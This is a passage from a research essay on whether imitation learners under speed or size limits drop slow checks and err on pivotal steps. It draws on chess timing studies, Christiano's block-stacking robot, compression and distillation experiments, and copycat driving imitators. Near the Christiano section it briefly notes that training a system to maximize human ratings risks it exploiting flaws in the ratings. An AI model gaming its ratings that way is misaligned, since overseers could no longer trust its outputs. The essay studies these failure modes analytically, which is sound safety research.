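Suppose the duplicate check lowers the loss by L bits on a fraction f of requests. If L is 5, the check raises the probability of what Dana did from about 1/32 to nearly 1. Over N requests, it lowers the total loss by N·f·L bits, and the learner keeps the check if this reduction exceeds the runtime penalty.

Under the variant of Filan and colleagues, the cost has two parts. If describing the check takes d bits and including it makes the imitator s times slower overall, the learner keeps it when

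N·f·L > d + log₂ s

A thousandfold slowdown costs about 10 bits, once, however long the log. With L at 5, two duplicates are enough to repay it. (Schmidhuber's original is more lenient still. It doubles both d and the saving but not the charge for time, so a single duplicate almost exactly covers the slowdown.)

Describing the check can add a much larger penalty than the slowdown does. Dana finds about three duplicates a year, so her three-year log contains nine, and the check saves 45 bits. After the slowdown penalty, 35 bits are left to describe it, or about four characters of ordinary text. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the learner needs 202 duplicates, which is 67 years of Dana's work. If the imitator can already compare amounts and dates, and 30 more bits are enough to combine those abilities, it needs only eight duplicates. A logarithmic runtime penalty is therefore small compared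 with the ordinary preference for short descriptions. With enough data, the check will overcome both penalties, because the bits it saves grow with N and the penalties don't.

A flat charge works differently. Let c be the number of operations the check takes, and suppose that it runs on every request. Each request then brings an average saving of f·L bits and a charge of r·c bits. The number of requests cancels, apart from the one-time cost of the description, so the learner keeps the check in the long run only if

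f·L > r·c

Suppose the check takes a million operations and the penalty is one bit per 100 million operations. Then r·c is 0.01 bits per request, but the check saves only 0.0003 × 5 = 0.0015 bits per request. The learner therefore drops the check, and more data would not change that. At this penalty rate, it drops any million-operation check that saves 5 bits when it matters but matters in fewer than one in 500 requests.

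L and f are not quite independent, because an imitator assigns lower probability to rarer events and so has a larger loss when one occurs. If the imitator could not tell at all which requests were duplicates, omitting the check would add about 13 bits of loss per duplicate instead of 5. Even then, including the check would reduce the loss by only about 0.004 bits per request, and the learner would drop it.

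The imitator could instead run the check only on the requests where it matters. The penalty would then fall to f·r·c, and f would cancel from both sides of the condition, leaving L > r·c. Here L is 5 and r·c is 0.01, so the imitator would keep the check no matter how rare duplicates are.

It is hard to know when to run the full check. Suppose a quick test takes b operations on every request and triggers the full check on a share k of them, including all the real duplicates. The learner keeps both the test and the check if f·L > r·(b + k·c). If the test takes 1,000 operations and flags 1% of requests, the two together add 0.00011 bits per request, well below the saving of 0.0015, even though 97% of the flagged requests are not duplicates. If the test flagged more than about 15% of requests, the learner would drop both.

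| Penalty | The learner keeps the check if | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | N·f·L > d + log₂ s | Eventually keeps it |
| Flat charge, check always runs | f·L > r·c | None |
| Flat charge, check runs only when it matters | L > r·c | None |
| Flat charge, quick test sets off the check | f·L > r·(b + k·c) | None |

(The rows for a flat charge leave out the cost of the description, which enough data makes negligible.)

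Some imitators use a quick test to decide how much to search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) describes Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million human games to predict the next move and how long a person would think about it. Before moving, Allie explores a number of possible continuations proportional to the predicted thinking time. Predicting the time takes almost no extra computation, because it is one more output of a network that has to run anyway. In tests covering 7,483 games against human players, the version with this adaptive search came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average, on a scale where beginners have around 1,000 points and grandmasters 2,500.

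A change of bank details is as easy to flag as a difficult chess position, because anyone reading the request can see that the account number is new. Duplicate invoices are harder to flag, because most of the work of checking for them is finding out that two invoices bill for the same delivery. A runtime penalty therefore risks making an imitator leave out slow checks mainly when no quick test shows that they are needed.

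A conventional neural network, which does the same amount of computation for every prediction, is closer to the second row of the table. Fixing the network's size instead of penalizing operations has much the same effect, and the most useful ability that doesn't quite fit sets r. Huang and colleagues' rule that a small network keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and benefit then applies, but with that product divided by the computation each feature requires. Experiments on compressed models test this more directly.

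L can be small even when a decision is important. Suppose Dana spends two days deciding whether to sign a ten-year supply contract, then writes "yes" or "no". An imitator that considers both answers equally likely has a log loss of one bit, so a perfect model of her thinking could save only that one bit. Now suppose she spends ten minutes adding up a ledger and writes down a six-digit total. An imitator that can't do the sum loses almost 20 bits. Log loss therefore rewards modeling the arithmetic about twenty times as much as modeling the judgment, though the judgment took far longer and probably matters more. Important decisions often end in very short answers, so under a flat runtime penalty the thinking behind them is unusually easy to leave out.

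### Whether people think longer when more is at stake

The amount of money at risk does not appear in any of these conditions, so stakes matter only indirectly, if pivotal actions tend to be rarer than others, take more computation, need longer descriptions or, like Dana's yes or no, save fewer bits. The time a person spends thinking is some evidence of how much computation an imitator needs, but the imitator may find a shortcut to a conclusion that took the person an hour, or may need a long calculation to predict something the person did without effort.

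Chess is a good test case because websites record the time of every move and engines can estimate how much each move mattered. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed 519 million moves from more than 12 million games on Lichess. For each position, they compared the move the engine Stockfish chooses after a very shallow search with the move it chooses after a deep one. The benefit of computation is the difference in winning chances between the two moves.

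At all 11 time limits, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. Compared with no benefit, a gain of 40 percentage points added about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship was stronger among better players, and it flattened as the benefit grew. The correlation within a single player's game was weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

Players also slowed down in positions where it was hard to tell in advance that a deep search would only confirm the obvious move. An imitator that skipped the thinking in those positions would usually predict the right move anyway. Similarly, Dana may run her check hundreds of times a year, but its effect appears in the log only when it uncovers something, and only those cases count toward f.

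Russek and colleagues interpret their results through rational metareasoning, a theory that says a person should keep thinking whenever the expected improvement in the outcome is worth the time. In its simplest version, each second carries a fixed penalty, much as each operation does for a learner with a runtime penalty. In real games the penalty per second rises as the clock runs down, which helps explain why the curve flattens. A chess player weighs time against the chance of winning, whereas the learner's objective trades it off against predictive accuracy. A person will do a slow check that rarely changes anything because a mistake would be a disaster, but the objective of a learner that copies the person provides no corresponding reason to keep the check.

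Difficulty seems to explain part of the link between stakes and time. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) studied about 1,660 positions that engines rate as equal, although in some of them one side tends to do worse in practice. Players took about 67% longer to move when they had the side that tends to do worse than when they had the side that tends to do better, after adjustment for time limits and the stage of the game. A win is worth the same to both sides, so the extra time probably reflects a harder decision.

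People play fast when the right move is both important and obvious. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) compared thinking time with the gap in value between the best and second-best moves, using about 3,300 moves by strong players in games of one to ten minutes. Average thinking time clearly fell as the gap widened. It was longest when the gap was around a tenth of a pawn, which rarely matters, and short when the second-best move would lose several pawns' worth of advantage, which usually decides a game between strong players. Recapturing after the opponent takes a queen is a typical case. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the larger study, because a shallow search also finds the recapture, so the measured benefit of computation is zero.

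Yet the recapture is as pivotal as any move in chess. So pivotal steps take more thinking time when a first impression is misleading, but the relationship between stakes and thinking time roughly reverses when that impression is correct.

Time pressure also breaks the link, because players decide fastest when they are making their worst mistakes. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) reports that players with less than 5% of their starting time left moved in 1.2 seconds on average, against 4.5 seconds for players with more than half of it. The average move by players short of time was 1.36 pawns worse than the engine's choice, compared with 0.60 when players had plenty of time.

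Dziwniel and Lu also trained two nearly identical imitators on such games and gave only one of them the clock information. In severe time trouble, the one without it correctly predicted 56.6% of moves, against 59.1% for the other. This gap was about four times as wide as when players had ample time. In time trouble, the imitator without the clock also blundered less often than humans did, in 9.5% of positions rather than 11.6%. These errors do concentrate on consequential moves, but they came from missing information, which would add only four inputs to the 64 squares of the board, rather than from a shortage of computing power. Severe time trouble made up 3% of the test positions, so it accounted for only about a tenth of the overall gain in accuracy from adding the clock.

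Emergencies outside chess are often similar. A driver brakes for a child in the road within about a second. Before each takeoff, airline pilots set a speed beyond which they won't stop, so they don't have to work out what to do if an engine fails. Dana hangs up at once on anyone who asks for the payment system's password. These people did the thinking earlier, during training or planning, and need only its result in the moment, so a runtime penalty would hardly affect their reactions.

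A preference for short descriptions might lead an imitator to leave out an expert's fast intuitions. A fast reaction can rest on years of experience, and an imitator may need many bits to represent what the expert recognizes instantly. Schmidhuber's prior halves a program's weight for each doubling of running time but quarters it for each added bit of length, so it favors slow reasoning with a short description over fast intuition with a long one unless the difference in speed is vast. Dana's rule about passwords is quick to apply and simple to describe, but her sense that an email from a regular supplier sounds slightly wrong may be quick and very hard to describe.

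Fraud has the opposite effect. A thief will make a payment request look routine, so that a quick reader would approve it and only a slow comparison with old records shows the problem. Chess traps also rely on a misleading first impression. When an adversary chooses the situation, the steps that matter most will tend to be those where the first impression is wrong and no quick test would reveal the error. A flat penalty on computation does the most damage at those steps. In the rest of Dana's work, the evidence supports only a modest tendency for important decisions to take longer. A logarithmic penalty would barely grow as a result, since doubling the thinking adds only one bit.

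### The robot that copies only the failures

The learners so far could reproduce the behavior that takes longer to compute, but sometimes left it out. Christiano considers an imitator that can't reproduce it at all. In an example from *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise, the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Christiano claims that the robot's best copy of the person fails every time under many natural definitions of "best", including the smallest KL divergence.

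The claim depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. The three possible outcomes are a fast success, a slow success and a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot's probability of a collapse is x, its probabilities are 0, 1 − x and x.

Start with the divergence from robot to person, which averages over what the robot does:

KL(robot‖person) = (1 − x) · ln[(1 − x)/0] + x · ln(x/0.05)

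Christiano is exactly right in this direction. The person never stacks slowly, so any slow success makes the score infinite. Only a robot that always fails has a finite score, ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

Log loss uses the other direction, from person to robot:

KL(person‖robot) = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/x)

This is infinite for every x, because the person succeeds quickly 95% of the time and the robot never does. All robots therefore get the same worst possible score, including the one that always fails.

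Real predictors rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. This breaks the tie, and which robot wins depends on where the small probability of a fast success comes from. Suppose the robot's predicted distribution always includes a one-in-a-million chance of a fast success, whatever the robot tries to do. The 0.95 term is then the same for all robots, and the remaining term is smallest when x is as large as possible. The robot that always fails therefore has the lowest divergence, at 12.93 nats, compared with 13.08 for a robot that fails 5% of the time. Suppose instead that a robot trying to stack slowly occasionally finishes in 3 seconds. Its chance of a fast success is then proportional to 1 − x, and the divergence is lowest at x = 0.05. Log loss is then lowest for a robot that succeeds as often as the person but more slowly, which is nearly what its owner wanted.

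| How the copy is scored | Best failure rate |
|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 100% |
| KL divergence from robot to person | 100% |
| KL divergence from person to robot (log loss), no fast successes | All tie at infinity |
| The same, with a fixed tiny chance of a fast success | 100%, by 0.15 nats |
| The same, with slow attempts that sometimes finish fast | 5% |
| Accuracy of an ideal judge who sees one attempt | Anything from 5% to 100% |

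The last row also weakens one of Christiano's supporting claims, that the robot is hardest to distinguish from the person when it always fails. A judge who sees one attempt, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, can correctly identify who made it 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails only as often as the person.

A score that placed a slow success closer to a fast success than to a collapse would solve the problem for blocks, but such a distance is much harder to define for written answers. Suppose Dana reconciles a ledger and writes a six-digit total 95% of the time, and otherwise writes that she couldn't reconcile it. An imitator that can't do the arithmetic gets the lowest log loss by giving 5% to the admission and spreading the other 95% evenly over all possible totals. Sampling from that forecast almost always produces a confident wrong number. Minimizing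 the divergence in the other direction produces an imitator that always admits failure. The same inability therefore causes an error of commission under log loss and an error of omission under the reverse score. The penalty that keeps a language model near its base model during reinforcement learning normally uses the reverse direction, so imitation training and reinforcement learning can push the same weakness toward different errors.

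Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want that guarantee, since the useful robot does something the person never does. He suggests falling back on maximization, for instance by having someone rate how well each action reproduces the intended behavior and training the system to get high ratings. That would favor slow stacking, but it would also bring back the risk that the system exploits flaws in the ratings. Avoiding that risk was a large part of the reason for imitating people.

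It is unclear how often an imitator will be limited like the robot. A larger model or more data may remove the limitation, and the duplicate check shows that a learner can often keep computationally demanding behavior by running it only when needed. Christiano has said that the argument is mainly motivated by imitating an amplified agent. In that case the shortfall is by design, because each round of distillation has to fit a more capable demonstrator into a faster model.

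## Evidence from compressed, smaller and faster models

If the demonstrator is a neural network, researchers can give it and its copy any input and see exactly where they differ. Engineers often make smaller or faster copies to save memory and computation. *Pruning* sets some of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to zero, and *quantization* stores the weights less precisely. Distillation can produce a smaller network, or one that immediately gives answers the original reached step by step. Engineers usually check that the average score has barely dropped, and some researchers have also checked which answers changed.

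### Hard images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained networks to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test, and pruned them to different degrees. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But the loss was uneven. In 637 categories, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. (The pruned networks learned from the same labels as the unpruned ones, not from their outputs, so they are imitators only in a loose sense.)

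For each test image, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common label among 30 unpruned networks with the most common label among 30 pruned ones. The two labels differed for about 10% of the images. An unpruned network got only about 40% of these affected images right, compared with 81% of the rest. People who looked at a sample judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, like telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also about twice as likely to have a wrong or inadequate label.

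The errors therefore concentrated on difficult images, and some were just different answers to a question that had no good answer. The role of rarity is less clear. ImageNet's categories are roughly equal in size, so frequency can't explain much of the difference between categories, although Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning hurts unusual examples most. The experiment can't show whether errors concentrate on consequential cases, because none of the mistakes in it have consequences.

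Quantization did less damage, and in its mildest form the damage was spread evenly across categories. With 16-bit weights, 58 categories shifted significantly, barely more than the 50 or so expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, but the majority label changed for about 2,000 of the 50,000 test images, apparently because some images are sensitive to even slight changes in the model.

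### Close decisions

The same thing happens in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that training or other software can favor the better ones. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models to 4 bits and compared each with its original on pairs of answers. The quantized version preferred a different answer from the original in 1.1% to 12.3% of pairs, depending on the model and method. In one model, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 of the changes were for the worse and 59 for the better.

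Nearly all the changes were in close decisions. Let m be the difference between the original model's scores for the two answers, and σ the typical amount by which quantization alters that difference. If the alteration behaves like normally distributed noise, the decision changes with probability

Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie changes half the time and a gap of 2σ only about 2% of the time. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of changes in all 30 settings that Shewale and colleagues tested with models of this kind, but between 89% and 100% of the changes did fall within 2σ of a tie. Larger models made fewer such close decisions, so quantization changed fewer of their choices.

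Social bias tests show a similar pattern. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak's *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarizes *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which covers 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same, and the switches concentrated on questions where the original model was least certain.

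Close decisions are often unimportant. When Shewale and colleagues used quantized reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, quantization changed the pick for 15% to 66% of problems but the final answer for only 3% to 10%. Many of the 64 solutions reach the same answer, so choosing a different one usually does no harm. In this case, the errors were not concentrated on pivotal steps and, if anything, were less common there.

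An adversary can change that by making a bad option look nearly as good as the right one. Shewale and colleagues also tested 1,260 problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. Under the simplest quantization method, models with fewer than 8 billion parameters switched from right to wrong 146 times and from wrong to right 54 times. The models had started with many more right decisions than wrong ones, and each right decision was less likely to change, so these counts don't show that quantization disproportionately affects right decisions. With another quantization method and a different family of models, more decisions switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A thief who sends Dana's desk a nearly convincing invoice is therefore choosing the kind of decision that a compressed imitator is most likely to get wrong, whatever the amount.

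### Rare words and rare facts

Singh and colleagues tested whether 27 quantized language models could still define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, each of the eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost at least 20% of the definitions it had known, and the worst lost 67%. All eight lost more rare words than common ones, and the difference was significant for six. Most models above 3 billion parameters kept nearly all the definitions at this setting, and every model above 1 billion did at a milder 4-bit setting.

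The small models kept using words they could no longer define. One had correctly described a dirge as a mournful song, but later lost that knowledge and so misused the word, writing, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe."

Average loss did not predict this damage well. Quantization raised perplexity by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another (about 0.37 and 0.39 nats per token), but the first model lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%. At least in the first model, nearly all of the extra loss must have come from something other than forgotten rare words.

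To compare rarity with other causes of failure, Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight language models in seven ways, including pruning, quantization and random noise, and tested them on 16 tasks. Of the facts a model knew when intact, it lost those with rare answers first. The rank correlation between a fact's survival and the frequency of its answer in a large body of training text was 0.38 for science questions. The correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model had to copy from its prompt rather than recall.

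But rarity was the weakest of three influences. The share of ability that survived differed by 0.17 between the most and least familiar quarters of facts. It differed by 0.33 between the tasks where the intact model most and least strongly preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. The largest difference, 0.42, was between answer formats. The ability to choose from a list survived longest, and the ability to write the answer twice, separated by a comma, failed first. About two-thirds of the errors in that format contained the correct answer in the wrong layout.

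*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models and grouped questions by how well known their subjects were. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy proportionally more for famous subjects than for obscure ones, the opposite of errors concentrating on rare cases. With 4-bit quantization, each group kept about the same share of its original accuracy, to within roughly five percentage points for most methods. Even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong, often with fairly high confidence.

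Wang and Bagci offer two explanations for the conflict. The first is that Wu and colleagues measured the popularity of the subject rather than the answer. A question about an obscure village may have a well-known country as its answer. In Wang and Bagci's data on capital cities, the capital's frequency predicted whether a fact survived, even among countries of similar frequency, while the country's frequency had no consistent independent effect. This explanation seems good. The second, that Wu and colleagues included facts the original model never knew, is weaker because they also counted losses among previously correct answers alone. Answers about obscure subjects still survived better. One lightly pruned model lost 19% of those answers, against 38% to 40% for better-known subjects.

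Studies also disagree about whether compression damages knowledge or reasoning more. *UniComp* (2026) reports that factual recall holds up best and that multi-step reasoning, languages other than English and instruction following suffer most. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. If accuracy falls from 65% to 45% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, the model has lost half of its ability above chance. The same fall on a test with written answers is a loss of less than a third. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of what compression damages first, and in nine of them the differences shrank, vanished or reversed after corrections of this kind. However, their own ranking did not hold reliably for long answers, and pruning did make multi-step reasoning more fragile.

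None of these tests weighted errors by their consequences. Wang and Bagci point out that an uncommon diagnosis is a rare answer that can matter a great deal, but they didn't test medical decisions. The evidence supports a higher error rate on weakly held knowledge and, less consistently, on rare knowledge, but it doesn't show that errors are more common on important knowledge.

### Which tokens change the reasoning

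Comparing two models token by token shows the consequences of errors more directly. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict each of 7.6 million tokens of reasoning written by a model with 32 billion, given all the preceding text. DeepSeek had trained both models to imitate its much larger R1. The small model's top prediction differed from the large model's on 10.8% of the tokens, from 6.8% in mathematics to 20.2% in general question answering.

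Many of these differences were trivial, such as "let us" for "let's". To identify the others, Fu and colleagues inserted the small model's token, had the large model finish the sentence, and had a third model judge whether the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed. If so, they called the token divergent. Divergent tokens made up 4.9% of all tokens and 46% of those that differed.

The share of tokens that would change the final answer is probably much lower, though Fu and colleagues didn't measure it. Each text contained about 180 divergent tokens on average. If each of these changed the final answer, the small model would almost never be right, but on its own it solved 12% of problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 57% for the large model.

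Most of that gap nevertheless came from a small share of tokens. Fu and colleagues took 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved and had the small model write everything except the divergent tokens. With the large model supplying those tokens, 3% of the text, the pair solved 16 of the 17 problems. In a larger test, a third network was trained to predict which tokens would be divergent and pass only those to the large model. This system solved 55% of AIME problems, with the large model writing 12.4% of the tokens. When the third network was instead trained to pass on every token that might differ between the two models, accuracy fell to 40%, although the large model wrote slightly more of the text.

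Correcting the right few errors repairs most of the damage, which is the clearest evidence from these experiments that harm is concentrated. But it doesn't show that the small model errs more often on pivotal steps. Fu and colleagues looked for divergent tokens only where the two models already disagreed, so nobody knows how many equally important tokens the small model got right. The comparison also uses only each model's most likely token, so it doesn't measure each token's share of the excess loss.

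Fu and colleagues found that rare tokens were more likely to be divergent. The small model was also much less certain on divergent tokens, with an average entropy (a measure of how spread out its predictions are) 3.8 times as high as on other tokens. Rarity, difficulty and consequence therefore overlapped, at least among the differences they examined.

### Reasoning squeezed into direct answers

An imitator under time pressure may have to give the answer without the reasoning. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a single 70-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student. The model first produced results slowly, by writing out intermediate text. Yu and colleagues then deleted that text and trained the model to produce the results directly.

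| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through described flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia despite a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge chatbot answers (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solve school mathematics word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

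The first four skills remained, and the last was lost entirely. Solving a word problem takes a series of steps that each depend on the one before and that differ from problem to problem, whereas joining last letters follows the same simple procedure every time. The losses followed computational difficulty, and the stakes were equally low for every skill.

Three of the distilled skills outperformed the slow method they were trained on, which a faithful copy could not do. Yu and colleagues generally ran the slow method several times and kept only the answers that the runs agreed on. On the letter task, this filter raised the student's accuracy from 87.5% to 98%. The same filter could harm an imitator of Dana, because it would remove her one phone call in 200 along with her mistakes.

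Other training methods can preserve longer calculations. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained small networks to reproduce a teacher's internal states, and they multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy without writing out any steps. The same approach reached only about 20% on school word problems. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), student models trained to answer directly wrote responses 27 times shorter than those trained on full reasoning, and their accuracy was only 4.6% lower. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, 2026) reports that training a model to absorb all or part of its own reasoning can improve its performance while making it faster.

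The best training setup in *NaturalThoughts* taught students to reason in full on hard questions and answer easy ones directly. These students reached 38.9% accuracy, slightly higher than students trained on full reasoning for every question. They resemble an imitator that uses a quick test to decide when to run a slow check.

A network can be accurate on average and still rely on a shortcut. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to keep a running total that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12. The networks first learned to write every intermediate total, and the researchers then removed these totals from the training examples one at a time. Many networks learned to give the final total directly with nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs. But on inputs from a different distribution, far fewer of these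 networks succeeded compared with those that still wrote out their steps, and performance worsened as more steps were removed.

These totals were harder to learn for clocks with a prime number of hours, such as 11 or 13, than for clocks with 14, 15 or 16. Neither rarity nor importance determined which were hardest. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that a network can split a number like 15 into smaller factors and handle them in parallel. A demonstrator's supervisor would have no reason to expect more trouble with 13 than with 15.

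*Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024) likewise tests distilled skills on unfamiliar data. A small model that had learned to split mathematics questions into parts worked nearly as well as its teacher on reading comprehension. The score was 51.1 with the small model and 55.7 with the teacher. Small models that had learned to answer the questions scored below 18.

### Convincing form, wrong content

Some student models copy nearly everything from their teacher except what determines the answer. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student had to look up a number, use it to look up another, and so on. After training with the divergence from student to teacher, the student never broke the step-by-step format, but most of its lookups gave wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Training with the divergence from teacher to student, the direction that log loss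 uses, supplied the missing facts. The choice of direction determined what the copy lost, as it did with Christiano's robot.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The models learned from written records of a search that tries assignments and abandons those that can't work. Their training loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.003, but they solved only 1% to 7% of new problems. The proposed explanation is that the models learned to write a verdict on each attempt in the right form without having the evidence for it. Memorization of the training problems may account for part of the low loss, but the failure also didn't show up in tests where the models were given the correct steps so far and had to produce only the next one.

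Declaring a search branch dead takes only a few tokens, but everything that follows depends on them. The student has to do the search to get those tokens right, while the surrounding text is easy to predict. The structure of the task therefore makes the same tokens both hard to predict and consequential. Dana's check for duplicate invoices has the same structure, with a long comparison that ends in one short decision.

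### A limit on resources is not a speed prior

In all of these experiments, engineers limited the size of the model, the precision of its weights or the time it had to answer. None of them let a learner choose among predictors by weighing speed against accuracy, as a speed prior would. This difference matters most for pruning and quantization. Wang and Bagci found that short-answer tasks fail in nearly the same order under compression as under random damage to the same model, with a median correlation of 0.875. A runtime penalty would remove abilities whose computation adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, but random damage affects abilities regardless of how much computation they use. The shared order probably reflects how robust each ability is in the network. That supports the idea that errors fall on pivotal steps by accident more than the idea that a preference for speed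 pushes them there.

Distilling reasoning into direct answers is a closer analogy to a runtime penalty, because the student has less computation available. But the student's computation is capped, so it can't keep a slow routine for the cases that need it, even if the routine is valuable enough to justify a runtime penalty. These experiments may therefore exaggerate what such a penalty would remove, especially a logarithmic one. They could also miss some dangers, since a speed prior ranges over all possible programs, including many that behave unlike any network that engineers have trained.

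## Evidence from machines that imitate people

A person, unlike a network, makes each decision only once, so researchers can see what the person did but not how likely it was. Studies of machines that imitate people therefore rely heavily on consequences, such as crashes, lost games and survey results that are too uniform. The clearest failures come from simulated driving, although the drivers being imitated there were programs. Chess studies examine human decisions most closely.

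### Cars that never start

A driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds with a foot on the brake, then presses the accelerator when the light turns green. A camera taking ten pictures a second records 300 decisions, and the driver repeats the previous decision every time except the last. A program that ignored the road and copied the driver's previous action would be right 99.7% of the time. But when the program drives, it can only copy its own previous action, so if it starts with the brake on, it never moves.

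In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a similar example and call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions rarely change and the imitator can infer the last action from its observations. Two consecutive images may be enough, because they show whether the car is moving. Learning to recover the last action is then much easier than learning what the driver reacted to in the scene, and it scores almost as well. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the previous action in them is still the demonstrator's.

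Wen and colleagues looked for copycats in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine, and in every task the imitator was easier to predict than its demonstrator. The error in predicting the demonstrator was about 3 times the error in predicting the imitator for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and 38 times for a humanoid. The more repetitive an imitator was compared with its demonstrator, the worse it tended to perform. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move, and a walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action.

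Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same failure in a driving simulator. The imitators learned from a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The best imitator completed 97% of its trips without a collision in an empty town, but only 42% in dense traffic and 24% when the town and weather were also unfamiliar. On some failed trips, the car stopped and stayed there.

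These standstills became more common as the amount of training data grew, and in most tests an imitator trained on 10 hours of driving did better than one trained on 100. A shortage of examples can't explain this, since the missing mass shrinks as data accumulates. Codevilla and colleagues attribute it to a lack of variety, because most of the extra hours show the same few simple behaviors. The imitator also reacted better to cars of common models and colors, which is an ordinary effect of rarity.

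*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra information can also make imitators perform worse, because they may mistake something that accompanies an action for its cause. A car's own speed is a typical example. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces the standstills to the correlation between low speed and no acceleration in the recordings.

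These imitators output a single action instead of drawing one at random from a forecast. Random draws would only replace failures to act with wrong actions. Suppose a forecaster takes no account of the traffic light but correctly estimates that a waiting driver starts in one frame out of 300. Its excess loss is only 0.022 nats per frame, yet a car that draws its actions from these forecasts will drive off before the light turns green about 63% of the time.

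### More weight for moments of change

The later paper *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition for when training favors the copycat. Suppose the demonstrator's action changes unpredictably in a fraction ε of frames. The copycat has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 on the rest, so its average error is ε. A policy that watches the road makes small errors on all frames, averaging e. Training favors the copycat if e is larger than ε.

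In the traffic-light example, ε is 0.33%. A policy with an average error of 0.5% therefore loses to one that never starts, even if it starts promptly at every green light. (The argument isn't rigorous, as the 2021 paper acknowledges, because some third policy might drive well and also have a lower error than the copycat.)

The proposed remedy is to make the moments of change count for more. The researchers first train a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone. Frames where that network does badly are *changepoints*, such as the moment a driver brakes for a pedestrian. The imitator then trains as usual, except that errors at changepoints have a larger weight. The 2021 paper compared this with other methods in dense simulated traffic:

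| What the imitator sees, and how it trains | Trips completed, speed known | Trips completed, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Recent images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Recent images, extra weight on changepoints | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Recent images, extra weight on rare kinds of action | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Recent images, extra weight wherever the imitator errs | 3.0% | 10.0% |

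In the first column of results, putting extra weight on changepoints made the imitator much more accurate at those moments and slightly less accurate elsewhere, compared with ordinary training on recent images. Its average error on held-out recordings rose slightly, but it completed ten percentage points more trips. Choosing between the two imitators by average error would therefore have meant picking the worse driver. With the speed hidden, the same training reduced errors on both kinds of frame, which lowered the average error, and the driving improved too.

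The last two rows suggest that neither the rarity of an action nor the size of the imitator's error is a good guide to which frames matter. This evidence is weaker because a reweighting scheme can fail for other reasons. For instance, when the weights on changepoints were too large, the imitator neglected ordinary frames and sometimes couldn't stay in its lane.

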